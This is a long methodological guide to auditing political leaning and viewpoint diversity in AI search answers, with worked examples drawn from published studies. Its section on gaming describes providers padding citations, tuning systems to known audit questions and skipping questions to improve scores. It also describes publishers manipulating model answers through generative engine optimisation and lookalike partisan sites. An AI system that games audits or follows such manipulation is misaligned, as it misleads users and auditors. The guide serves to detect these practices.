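### Right of Google News, but left of centre

Yang's results appear to point the other way. Left-leaning and centre outlets together received more than 98% of the news citations from each provider.

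| Provider | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% |

(Yang's text gives the centre shares for Google and Perplexity the other way round, but Google's shares would then add up to 102.3% and Perplexity's to 97.6%.)

The two studies can both be right, because one measures leaning relative to Google News and the other uses fixed boundaries. Suppose Google News lists five left-centre outlets (−1 each), four in the centre (0) and one right-centre outlet (+1), for an average of −0.4. A model lists three left-centre outlets and seven in the centre, for an average of −0.3. The model's average is to the right of Google News's, even though the model lists no right-leaning outlets. The real systems could plausibly look like this, since earlier audits cited by Yang found that Google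 tended to show more left-leaning sources than right-leaning ones.

The scales also differ. On the DomainDemo scale, a site that both parties share at typical rates scores about −0.16, which is 0.17 from Yang's left boundary and 0.49 from his right one. His categories therefore make it easier for an outlet to count as left-leaning than as right-leaning. This probably doesn't explain the whole imbalance, since OpenAI's models cited left-leaning outlets about 48 times as often as right-leaning ones, but it makes the ratio hard to interpret.

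The questions differed too. Minici and colleagues asked about politics and current affairs, whereas most users in Yang's data asked about subjects such as technology, health and entertainment. His centre share includes the gaming site Dexerto and the health site Healthline, and his left-leaning share includes Know Your Meme, a site about internet jokes. An auditor interested in political news should exclude non-political questions or report them separately. OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models in his study.

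An auditor would avoid much of the confusion by publishing both each system's full distribution on a stated scale and its difference from the search engine on the same questions. Repeating the calculation with a second list of outlet ratings would show whether the result depends on the raters.

### Outlet names or article content?

A model might cite left-leaning outlets because of their names or because of what their articles contain. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) separated the two influences with an experiment in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, a paper at the EMNLP conference on language processing. For each of 1,340 news events from 2024, they paired a left-leaning article with a right-leaning one, using AllSides labels. Five models answered a question about each event and had to cite one of the two articles. The researchers ran every question with the articles in both orders.

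The score for each model is the number of left-leaning citations minus the number of right-leaning ones, as a percentage of the total. GPT-4o's score of 9.15 means it cited the left-leaning article about 54.6% of the time. In a second version of the test, the researchers removed the outlets' names, and in a third they swapped the names between the two articles.

| Model | Names shown | Names removed | Names swapped | Effect of content | Effect of names |
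|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 1.4 | −4.7 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0 | 1.2 | −2.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.6 | 4.1 | −3.3 | 3.7 | 7.0 |

The last two columns assume that the effects of content and names add together. The score with names shown is then content plus names, and the score with names swapped is content minus names. Half the sum of the two scores gives the effect of content, and half the difference gives the effect of names.

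Outlet names had the larger effect in four of the five models, which supports the paper's title. The exception was GPT-4o, which still preferred the left-leaning articles when they carried right-leaning outlets' names. Dai and colleagues overstate the result for both OpenAI models when they conclude that swapping the names almost completely reverses the bias.

The models could identify outlets' political leanings from their names. GPT-4o did so 99.8% of the time, but was right only 63.6% of the time when given an article's text without the outlet's name, where guessing would give 50%. Conventional retrieval programs, which rank pages by relevance, scored between −2.8 and 1.6 on the same pairs with the names shown.

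Asking the models to avoid bias strengthened their preference for left-leaning outlets in nearly all cases. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) similarly found that most models favoured left-leaning and centrist sources, using a larger set of 3,855 events, each with a left, a centre and a right article. Telling those models to avoid bias made little difference. Hiding outlets' names reduces the preference, but also removes information that helps a model recognise an unreliable publisher.

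The wording of the question mattered more than the names did. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 6.8 to 19.4 when GPT-4o wrote the questions from the left-leaning article alone, and fell to −13.1 when it wrote them from the right-leaning article. The user descriptions in the Google News study had no such effect, perhaps because the topic stayed neutral.

The experiment is limited because its labels describe outlets rather than individual articles, and because a forced choice between two short passages is much simpler than a live search. It also found a far smaller gap than Yang did. A model that chooses left-leaning articles 55% of the time would cite them about 1.2 times as often as right-leaning ones, so most of the imbalance in Yang's data probably arises before this step or from how he classified outlets. OpenAI has since replaced both of its models in the experiment. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5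 also have successors, but anyone can still download them.

### Averages that hide extremes

A set of extreme sources can have an average leaning of zero. Suppose one system cites ten outlets that each score 0 on Media Bias/Fact Check's scale, and another cites five at −8 and five at +8. Both average 0, but the second system's users see only extreme sources. The average distance from zero is 0 for the first system and 8 for the second. A count of citations in each category also shows the difference and is easier to read.

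Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of the outlets cited in each answer and counted the answer as neutral only if the average was exactly 0. By this measure Grok was the least neutral system, with only 16% of its answers at 0. But the measure would also count an answer as neutral if it cited the two extremes equally. It would count an answer as not neutral if its only source scored −0.5, even though Media Bias/Fact Check puts such a source in its least biased category. Gemini's answers were especially easy to misjudge, since 62% of those with any rated source had only one.

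Averaging over many answers can also hide slants that differ with the question. GPT-4o-mini's scores of 19.4 for left-leaning questions and −13.1 for right-leaning ones average about 3, which is nearly balanced, even though people on each side would mostly see citations that matched the slant of their questions. The auditor should therefore report how leaning varies between answers as well as the overall average.

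### Reading leaning beside reliability

A system that avoids unreliable outlets may also shift its citations to the left. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* listed 1,231 low-credibility outlets on the right and 527 on the left in July 2026. The site attributes the gap to the large number of right-leaning sites that users submit, to networks of partisan sites posing as local news, and to false claims about subjects such as vaccines and elections. Critics see the gap as evidence of biased ratings, and the totals alone aren't enough to settle the dispute.

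Suppose a search for pages on rent control finds 150 from rated outlets. Of the 100 pages from reliable outlets, 40 are from left-leaning outlets, 40 from centrist ones and 20 from right-leaning ones. Of the 50 from unreliable outlets, 10 are from the left, 5 from the centre and 35 from the right. Right-leaning outlets therefore supply 37% of all the pages. A system that chose at random among the reliable pages would give right-leaning outlets 20% of its citations. It would appear to underrepresent them by 17 percentage points when compared with all 150 pages, but would show no political preference when compared with the reliable pages alone.

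Real systems seem to avoid outlets with poor ratings. In Yang's data, high-quality outlets received between 90% (Perplexity) and 96% (OpenAI) of the news citations that had a quality rating. The auditor should therefore report leaning separately for reliable and unreliable outlets. If right-leaning outlets make up a smaller share of the reliable citations than of the reliable pages available, reliability doesn't explain the imbalance.

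The reliability rating must not already include leaning. Media Bias/Fact Check's overall credibility score gives three points for being least biased, two for left-centre or right-centre, and one for left or right. A small centrist outlet that is more than ten years old and has a "high" factual rating scores 7, which counts as high credibility. A small outlet on the left or right with the same age and factual rating scores 5, which counts as medium credibility. An auditor using this score would find centrist outlets more credible partly because the formula gives them more points. The site's separate factual rating is a better choice, although one-sidedness still counts for 10% of it. AllSides does not rate accuracy.

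Different lists can also disagree about reliability. Minici and colleagues found that Claude's outlets were slightly less factual than those in Google News according to Media Bias/Fact Check. According to Wikipedia editors' list of frequently discussed sources, all three models cited more reliable outlets than those in Google News. The paper's statistics imply that Media Bias/Fact Check covered about 86% of the articles and Wikipedia's list only 56%, so the two results partly describe different outlets.

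Neither leaning nor a general reliability score shows whether a government controls an outlet. Gemini gave more prominence than Google News did to Anadolu Agency, Turkey's state-run news service. In a memo, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank that campaigns on national security, argues that models can't yet judge whether a source is state-aligned or journalistic. It adds that readers who follow the links may find more polarising material than the answer contained. An auditor can record state control in a separate column and report the share of citations that go to state-controlled outlets alongside leaning and reliability.

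## Measuring which viewpoints reach the answer

Leaning scores describe outlets, so they can't show which views reach the reader. For that, the auditor has to label the text of the answers and of the pages they cite. The work has four steps:

1. State the proposition, such as "rent control makes housing more affordable".
2. List the viewpoints on it before looking at any answers.
3. Label the cited pages and the passages of each answer, using the same instructions for both.
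4. Compare the two sets of labels.

With different instructions for pages and answers, a gap between the two could come from the labelling.

### Choosing the viewpoints and the labels

An auditor has to compile the list of viewpoints before reading the answers, because a list drawn from the answers would leave out any view that every system ignores. Suppose no system mentions the argument that rent control discourages tenants from moving to homes that suit them better. An auditor who compiled the list from council hearings, party programmes and research reviews would probably include this argument and notice that the answers omit it. An "other" category also helps to record views that the list missed.

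Some researchers build the list of viewpoints from what people write. PluralEval, a benchmark described in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), takes individual opinions from crowd discussions, groups similar ones, and has a model judge which groups' opinions an answer expresses. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* advises merging paraphrases so that one position doesn't count twice, and suggests that different groups of people may need different lists. For example, landlords and tenants might disagree about which views of rent control are defensible.

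The auditor then has a choice of labels.

| Labels | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, against, neither | "Against" | Quick to apply | Hides the strength of a view and the reasons for it |
| Seven-point scale | −1, "somewhat opposing" | Separates mild views from strong ones | Requires fine judgements |
| List of arguments | "Reduces new building" | Shows which reasons reach the reader | Depends on who wrote the list |
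| Claims grouped by software | "Berlin froze rents in 2020" | Needs no list and works on a very large scale | Many claims take no side |

*Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju, 2020) scores each page's viewpoint from −3 (strongly opposing) to +3 (strongly supporting). On whether zoos should exist, a page scores −2 if its writer wants to work towards closing them, and +1 if its writer admits their faults but thinks they benefit society. A page can score 0 because it sets out both sides, has no opinion or is irrelevant. An auditor should count these cases separately, since ten pages that each explain both sides are much more useful to a reader than ten irrelevant ones.

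One page can also contain several viewpoints, as a debate forum does. Labelling passages instead of whole pages mostly avoids this problem. Agrawal and colleagues similarly split each document into separate entries for the subjects it discussed, and this step alone accounted for much of the added diversity in what their system retrieved.

A list of arguments should contain full positions, because an answer can mention every topic and still miss a point of view. For rent control, the list should include "small landlords will sell up if they can't raise rents", not just "landlords". *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews written by models with reviews written by people. Gemini 2.5, when told to write as different personas, covered 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised. But all the models did considerably worse at reproducing whole perspectives,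 meaning the combinations of opinions found in human reviews.

Labels for an answer should also record whether it asserts a view or attributes it to someone. "Rent control reduces building" asserts a view, while "many economists say that rent control reduces building" attributes it. Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should attribute opinions to the people who hold them and show how much support each view has. *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2025) adapts the policy into a scale from 0 to 5, which three to five people used to score each of 300 answers. Of two answers about lowering the American drinking age, one that described only the case for lowering it scored 2, and one that briefly gave both sides scored 4.

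The paper's scale treats moral positions as equal to peer-reviewed studies, which Wikipedia does not do. This is reasonable for disputes about values, and the paper leaves out topics with a scientific consensus. On an empirical question, the same rule could reward answers for false balance.

### Whether viewpoint affects position

A search engine could return five pages on each side of a question but put all the supporting pages first, where readers are most likely to see them. Draws and colleagues adapted measures of fairness in rankings to detect this. All four of their measures have the form:

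Score = (1/Z) Σ F(i) / log₂(i + 1)

F(i) is the difference between the mix of viewpoints in the top i results and the mix in the whole list. Dividing by the logarithm gives more weight to the top of the list. The weight is 1 for the first result alone, 0.5 for the top three and 0.29 for the top ten. Z rescales the sum so that the most biased order should score 1. The measures differ in how they calculate F:

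- Normalised discounted difference (nDD) takes the share of one chosen viewpoint in the top i results and in the whole list, and uses the absolute difference.
- Normalised discounted ratio (nDR) does the same with the ratio of that viewpoint to all the others.
- Normalised discounted Kullback-Leibler divergence (nDKL) uses that divergence between the two mixes.
- Normalised discounted Jensen-Shannon divergence (nDJS) can compare all seven points of the scale at once.

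The researchers tested the measures on simulated lists of 700 labels, of which 180 to 300 opposed the proposition. They varied the bias in 21 steps and averaged the results over 1,000 lists at each step. In the nDJS test, the bias affected only one of the seven viewpoints.

| Measure | No bias | Chosen viewpoint pushed down | Chosen viewpoint pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| nDD | 0.08 | 0.55–0.85 | 1 |
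| nDR | 0.04 | 0.19–0.24 | Above 1 |
| nDKL | 0.03 | 0.40–0.78 | 1 |
| nDJS | 0.03 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.18–0.21 |

(The paper's text gives the two nDJS ranges the other way round, which contradicts its own formula for the bias.)

Bias against a small minority is the hardest to detect. If only a quarter of the pages oppose rent control, a run of supporting pages at the top is unsurprising. Draws and colleagues found that nDD best distinguishes between mild levels of bias, and nDKL between severe ones. They advise against nDR, partly because its scores can exceed 1. An nDJS score isn't comparable with the others because it uses a different Z. None of the scores indicates which side benefits, so the auditor has to report that separately.

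A more serious limit for audits is that the measures compare parts of a list only with the whole list. If all six links in an answer lead to pages in favour of rent control, every part has the same mix as the whole and the sum is 0. The largest possible sum is also 0, so the score is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. An auditor who recorded it as 0 would give a completely one-sided list a perfect result.

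To fix this, the auditor can compare the top i links with the baseline in the published plan, and set Z to the largest sum any list could produce against that baseline. The table does this for nDD, using a baseline of half for (F) and half against (A).

| Order of links | Original nDD | nDD against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| F F F A A A | 1 | 0.73 |
| F A F A F A | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| F F F F F F | Undefined | 1 |

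Short lists also produce high scores by chance. The first link must either support or oppose, so no order of three supporting and three opposing links scores below 0.51 on the original measure. A random order scores 0.67 on average. The auditor should therefore average the mix at each position over many runs before calculating the score. If half the runs begin with a supporting link and half with an opposing one, the average mix at the first position is even.

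Citation order may not reflect importance, so sentence order is often a better choice for a written answer. F(i) then compares the first i sentences with the baseline, and the values in the table apply to six sentences as they do to six links. The logarithmic discount is a common assumption about how people scan search results, but attention may fall differently within a paragraph, so the auditor should also report each stance's share of the text without a discount.

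### Viewpoint coverage and one-sidedness

Viewpoint coverage, the share of listed positions that appear in the answer, can be low even when the answer contains no errors. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that leading models often repeat the same few answers when many are valid. Longer answers have room for more positions, so the auditor should report average length alongside coverage. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, for example, ordinary models with no length limit wrote much longer answers than a model trained to cover many views concisely.

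One-sidedness measures how unevenly an answer treats the two sides:

One-sidedness = |f − a| / (f + a)

Here f is the number of words supporting the proposition and a is the number opposing it. The score is 0 for an equal split and 1 if only one side appears. An answer with no words on either side has no score, and the auditor should count such answers separately.

Suppose an answer cites ten pages about rent control, five on each side. Together, the pages contain all six arguments on the auditor's list, three for and three against. Of the answer's 240 words, 168 cover the three arguments for rent control, 24 cover the argument that rent control reduces building, and 48 give background. The answer omits the other two objections, that landlords neglect controlled homes and that rents rise elsewhere.

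| Measure | Cited pages | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| For / against / neither | 50% / 50% / 0% | 70% / 10% / 20% |
| Arguments for | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Arguments against | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| One-sidedness | 0 | 0.75 |

(The score for the cited pages counts pages instead of words.)

The total variation distance between the pages and the text is 0.40. The sources were balanced, so the imbalance arose when the model wrote the answer, and an audit of the links alone would have missed it. Overall coverage is 4 out of 6, but that figure doesn't show the difference between the two sides. Word counts are also limited, because one sentence reporting that most studies disagree could outweigh a paragraph of argument.

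### One-sided answers in DeepTRACE

In *DeepTRACE*, the best-known audit of one-sided answers, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 168 debate questions based on the website ProCon to nine public systems and collected the results in August 2025. Some of the systems were ordinary search products and others were "deep research" modes, which search in several rounds and write long reports. A language model split each answer into statements and labelled each one as agreeing with the question's slant, disagreeing with it or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side.

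| System | Statements per answer | Relevant statements | One-sided answers | One-sided and very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 141.6 | 87.5% | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| You.com deep research | 52.7 | 45.5% | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 30.1 | 22.5% | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 34.9 | 41.1% | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Gemini deep research | 23.9 | 12.4% | 80.1% | 11.2% |
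| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 13.2% | 94.8% | 0% |

Perplexity's ordinary search gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of the questions, and over 90% of its answers were very confident. By the study's standard, a rate of 40% or more is a problem, so every system in the table fails.

The questions take sides, so these rates don't show how the systems would answer a neutral question. For example, a user who asks why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels has requested reasons for one side, and it is arguably appropriate to give only those. The rates are better evidence that systems follow the user's slant. GPT-5's deep research mode, for instance, wrote a report against bottled water when asked why it should be banned and one in its favour when asked why it should not.

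The definition of one-sidedness is also a problem, because it counts an answer made up entirely of neutral statements as one-sided but not an answer with 99 statements for and one against. Copilot had the most one-sided answers but no overconfident ones, and few of its statements were relevant. This could mean that many of its answers hardly argued for anything.

Longer answers are also more likely to include an opposing statement by chance. If each relevant statement had a 2% chance of opposing the question's slant, an answer with 124 of them (the average for GPT-5 deep research) would have a 92% chance of containing at least one opposing statement, while an answer with three (the average for Gemini) would have a 6% chance. Part of the gap between these systems may therefore reflect differences in answer length. A score based on shares of text would be less sensitive to length.

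Grossman and colleagues took a simpler approach and looked at how answers to debate questions began. They found that 33.4% of Google's AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. The questions included whether militaries should use robots and whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. Most were probably less slanted than those in *DeepTRACE*, since they asked whether something should happen rather than why.

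The auditor should record an answer's opening stance separately from the viewpoints it covers. An answer that opens with "yes" may still explain both sides, and one that never states a position may give arguments for only one side. The opening stance is quick to label, and it is all that readers see if they stop after the first line.

### Claims from 27 systems and from web search

Labelling positions by hand limits an audit to a few topics. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) used software to compare factual claims across 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families with 200 prompts per topic, such as a request for an essay. Each model answered once from its training alone and once with passages from web pages that the researchers supplied.

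A language model broke the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims. A second program grouped two claims if each implied the other. The researchers then matched the samples by coverage and calculated the effective number of claims at order 1, using the same formula as for outlets. For comparison, they processed the text of up to 40 Google results per topic the same way.

The effective number of claims per topic was 3,110 for the search results and 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. Newer models were more diverse than older ones in every family except Qwen. Supplying web pages raised the models' average from about 940 claims to about 1,600. Smaller models produced more diverse claims than larger ones, possibly because larger models memorise more and so repeat the same material.

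The samples from web search were less complete than those from the models, so the true gap is probably larger than the measured one. However, the models received passages from only the top 20 results, while the comparison used up to 40. The search figure also describes what someone would find by reading dozens of pages, which few people do. None of the models was tested as a public search product.

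More claims don't necessarily mean more viewpoints. Statements of when the Berlin Wall went up and when it came down are different claims, but they don't conflict. False claims also raise the diversity score, and Wright and colleagues recommend considering factual accuracy alongside diversity. The study is strong evidence that models' answers are more repetitive than the web, but it can't show whether they leave out one side of an argument.

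Retrieval helped most on topics from countries for which the search results were themselves diverse (a correlation of 0.73). The researchers ran the searches from the United States. They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. The claims matched the English articles significantly better for topics from five of the eight countries, and the local-language articles significantly better for none. The prompts were in English, so this may not hold for people who ask in their own language. An auditor who lists viewpoints using only English sources could miss the same views that the models miss.

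### Whether broader retrieval leads to broader answers

Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026) found in *DIVERGE* that giving models more varied pages wasn't enough to stop them from repeating themselves. They took 100 open-ended questions from each of two collections and had four models answer each question ten times. The ten answers were less diverse with ordinary retrieval than without it. Reordering the pages for variety, shuffling them or searching with several queries didn't solve the problem.

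Wright and colleagues found that retrieval had the opposite effect, perhaps because they asked about each topic in 200 ways, and each prompt could bring up different passages. Hu and colleagues repeated the same question, so the model probably received much the same pages each time and made the same points. The two results are compatible if retrieval broadens what a system produces across many users but makes repeated answers to one question more alike.

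Hu and colleagues' own system, DIVERGE, has the model identify a viewpoint missing from its earlier answers, search for evidence on it, and write the next answer around it. This roughly doubled diversity, while quality, as rated by a model judge, fell by less than 2% on average. But the diversity score covers all ten answers together, so a user who reads only one might see a single unfamiliar viewpoint rather than a balanced account.

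Varied retrieval can also do harm. Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Balance*, added near-duplicates to document collections. Choosing varied documents helped when a question needed several pieces of evidence and the collection was highly repetitive. In collections with little repetition, it made the retrieved documents less relevant and the answers worse. They therefore recommend choosing varied documents only when the effective number of distinct documents in the top results is smaller than the number of pieces of evidence needed. Their method measures textual similarity, so it would need stance labels to tell whether both sides of a dispute were present.

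Agrawal and colleagues labelled opinions before retrieval, and got better answers as well as a more representative set of documents. Five people compared 48 pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them, and preferred the new system's in 79.2% of pairs (95% interval 65.0% to 89.5%). The five raters were colleagues of the researchers, and the study didn't test whether the answers gave readers an accurate idea of how opinion was divided. A change in retrieval may not change which viewpoints appear in the answers, so an auditor needs to label the answers before and after the change.

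### Errors in the labels

People often disagree about stance, so at least two should label a sample independently. Suppose two people label 100 passages and agree on 80. If each uses "for" 50 times, "against" 30 times and "neither" 20 times, they would agree on 38 by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the agreement between labellers, corrected for chance, is (0.80 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or 0.68. On a seven-point scale, a weighted version of this measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones is better, because −3 and −2 are nearly the same label. When agreement is low, the auditor should look at the disputed passages before blaming the labellers, because the proposition may be ambiguous.

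Large audits need a model to do most of the labelling. Venkit and colleagues compared their model judge's ratings with human ratings on 100 answers for confidence (a correlation of 0.72) and 100 statements for factual support (0.62). They report no such check for the labels behind their one-sidedness rates. Even a high correlation can't rule out a consistent bias, because a judge that rated every passage one point too favourable to rent control would still correlate perfectly with the human ratings.

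The judge may also come from the same company as a system under audit, as GPT-5 did in *DeepTRACE*. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* advises checking judges most carefully on views unfamiliar to them. Removing outlets' names before the judge labels a page is also sensible, since outlets' names affect models' responses.

A small error rate in labeling statements can cause a large error rate in a yes-or-no score for whether an answer includes both sides. If a judge mistakes 3% of supporting statements for opposing ones, an answer with 20 supporting statements and no opposing ones has a 46% chance of appearing to include both sides. The auditor should therefore check whole answers by hand as well as single statements.

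Errors in grouping claims also affect measured diversity. In Wright and colleagues' study, about 14% of the claims that belonged in a group were missing from it, according to a model judge. This would inflate the number of distinct claims, especially for a system that often rephrases the same point. Human judgements were only a moderately reliable standard, since two people's ratings of the groups had a correlation of 0.44.

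A hand-labelled sample allows the auditor to correct the judge's totals:

Corrected share = judge's share in all passages + (human share − judge's share in the sample)

Suppose a judge labels 2,000 passages and marks 20% as opposed to rent control. People then label a random 200 of them. In this sample, the judge marked 36 passages as opposed (18%) and the people marked 52 (26%). The correction is the 8-point difference, which raises the estimate for all 2,000 passages from 20% to 28%.

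The correction adds uncertainty. If the 8-point difference comes from 20 opposing passages that the judge missed and 4 that it wrongly marked as opposing, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. The hand labels alone would give a margin of about 6 points, so the judge's 2,000 labels add only a little precision in this example. A more accurate judge would add more. These margins are calculated as if passages were independent. In practice, the auditor should draw whole questions for the sample and resample them in the bootstrap.

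Each system needs its own correction for labeling errors. If a judge tends to label cautious objections as neutral, a system that words its objections cautiously will look more one-sided than a blunt one, even if both give the objections equal space. A single correction for all systems would not remove this difference.

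## How diversity scores can be gamed

Besides making labelling errors, people can distort a diversity score on purpose. A provider (the company that runs a search-using model) may do so to get a good result in a published audit. Publishers and political campaigns try to get their pages into the answers, which changes the scores even if they have never heard of the audit.

| Tactic | Who uses it | Effect on the scores | What reveals it |
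|---|---|---|---|
| Adding unused links | Provider | Number of outlets and effective number rise | Links that support nothing in the text |
| Filling a quota with weak sources | Provider | Mix of leanings widens, reliability falls | Leaning among reliable outlets alone |
| Tuning to known questions | Provider | All scores improve on those questions | Worse scores on hidden questions |
| Optimising pages for AI search | Publisher | The outlet's share rises; concentration can go either way | A jump in share larger than the sampling error |
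| Running lookalike sites | Campaign | Number of outlets rises, number of owners barely changes | Grouping by owner |
| Mass-producing text | Publisher | Number of rarely cited outlets rises | Detection software and a gap between low-order and high-order scores |

### Unused links and weak sources

The simplest tactic for a provider is citation padding, or adding links that the answer does not use. For example, an answer about rent control might make ten statements, eight for the policy and two against. It cites one page from each of five outlets, and each page supports two statements. The provider then adds links to five more outlets below the answer (one page for rent control and four against) without changing the text.

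| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets cited | 5 | 10 |
| Effective number, equal weights | 5 | 10 |
| Effective number, weighted by position (order 2) | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Cited pages for / against | 80% / 20% | 50% / 50% |
| Effective number, weighted by text supported | 5 | 5 |
| Statements for / against | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% |
| Links that support a statement | 100% | 50% |

Adding links to an answer of ten statements, without changing its text, can double the source count and make the links match a baseline of equal shares, but the reader still gets the same ten statements. Weighting the links by position reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Only measures of the text itself show that the content is unchanged.

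A provider could avoid detection by adding links to pages that repeat facts already in the answer. If the model wrote the answer from five pages and the provider added five more of this kind, all ten links would pass a check that each page supports the text. Intent is also hard to prove, because a company may add links as further reading for its users.

Quotas can also lead a model to cite unreliable sources. Suppose an answer has eight citations, all to reliable outlets and none of them right-leaning, and the provider requires that 20% of links go to right-leaning outlets. The search found only one reliable right-leaning page, so the model adds that page and one from an unreliable right-leaning site. The right-leaning share rises from 0 to 20%, but among citations to reliable outlets it reaches only 11% (one in nine). A viewpoint quota could also produce false balance on an empirical question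 with a clear answer.

### Tuning to the audit

A provider can improve its answers to the questions in an audit without improving its answers to anything else. It can obtain the questions even if the auditor doesn't publish them, because they pass through its servers.

Something similar happened after an experiment described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. NPR shared some of the failed queries with Microsoft, whose search engine, Bing, then stopped producing AI summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some of its responses.

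Correcting known errors is reasonable, and neither company necessarily did it to look better if the test were repeated. But repeating the test with the same 30 questions would now overstate how well the systems handle false stories in general.

A provider can improve a system's score by having it answer fewer questions, even if no answer gets better. If 10 of a system's 40 answers are one-sided, its rate of one-sided answers is 25%. If the system stops answering those 10 questions, the rate falls to 0 out of 30. The auditor can catch this by reporting how many questions the system answered in each round.

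### Optimisation for AI search

Publishers have long adjusted their pages to rank well in search engines. The equivalent for search-using models is generative engine optimisation (GEO), which aims to get a page into AI answers or give it more space there.

The claim that GEO can raise visibility by "up to 40%" comes from a 2024 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, which named the field. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each query and rewrote one of them. Adding quotations raised the rewritten page's share of the answer, weighted by position, from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative increase of 41%. Because the model was always given the page, the experiment couldn't show whether GEO makes a search more likely to find it.

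The shares of an answer add up to 100%, so when one page's share rises, the combined share of the others falls. When Aggarwal and colleagues edited pages to include references, the fifth-ranked source's share rose by 115.1% and the first-ranked source's fell by 30.3%. Obscure publishers who optimise their pages could therefore make an answer's sources look more even, while a leading outlet that did the same would make them more concentrated.

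*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that GEO works. For each of 80 fictional brands, the researchers published six web pages for the same product, one with the original text and five rewritten by different GEO methods. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to read the six pages and rank the products.

A method called CORE came first for 66% to 76% of the brands, depending on the system, compared with 17% expected by chance. CORE had used ChatGPT's earlier rankings as feedback, but it also did well on Gemini and Grok. Claude, which received the same text through the developer interface, ranked CORE last on average.

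Some of the gains may have come with reduced accuracy. One of the other methods adds statistics to a page, and the researchers' checking software flagged all 80 of the product descriptions produced with it for numbers that contradicted the specifications or weren't supported by them.

Kong and colleagues also gave the systems the addresses of the pages, so their experiment tested how the systems select pages, not how they search for them. In Martinez's survey, no technique had a stable effect over time and across platforms on whether a search would find a page. Some rewrites intended to attract citations even made pages harder to find. The observational data in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) don't show that publishing more pages helps.

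Generative engine optimization (GEO) can clearly influence a model's answer when the page is already in the model's input, at least for questions about products. The evidence that GEO can get a page into the search results is much weaker, and its effects may be different for political questions.

Optimisation is also hard to spot from citations alone. Sielinski found that uncertainty intervals for a site's share of SearchGPT's citations were commonly 5 to 7 percentage points wide, so a rise of that size could be chance. A page that appears in only one system isn't suspicious either, since 96.4% of the pages in Tannenbaum's small commercial test did. Examining the pages themselves may work better. *GEO-Flag* (2026), which tries to detect optimised pages, estimates that more than 65% of the citation links on such pages are hard to verify.

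### Sites that look independent

Campaigns can also set up websites that resemble local newspapers. Journalists call these "pink slime" sites. According to Interlochen Public Radio (2026), Metric Media, one of the largest networks, created about 1,200 of them and used them to promote right-wing candidates and the interests of corporate clients.

Suppose an answer cites three independent outlets once each, and a campaign gets three of its own sites cited once each as well. An audit that counted outlets would report a large improvement, because the number doubles from three to six. The order-2 effective number of owners would still be 3, because the campaign now has half of the citations and 1/(3 × (1/6)² + (1/2)²) = 3.

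In a test published in Politico on 25 September 2026, NewsGuard analysts put election prompts to seven chatbots and collected 168 answers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local news outlet.

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan lookalike site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
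| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

Only one of the 168 answers labeled a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site.

The percentages imply 24 answers per chatbot, so the 95% intervals are about 51% to 85% for ChatGPT and 15% to 49% for Grok. The audit therefore separates the highest rate from the lowest but provides little evidence about the order of the others. The prompts involved 12 sites that NewsGuard chose, six on each side, so 48.2% isn't an estimate for election questions in general. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

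Left-leaning lookalikes appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so the gap may reflect the supply of articles rather than a preference in the models.

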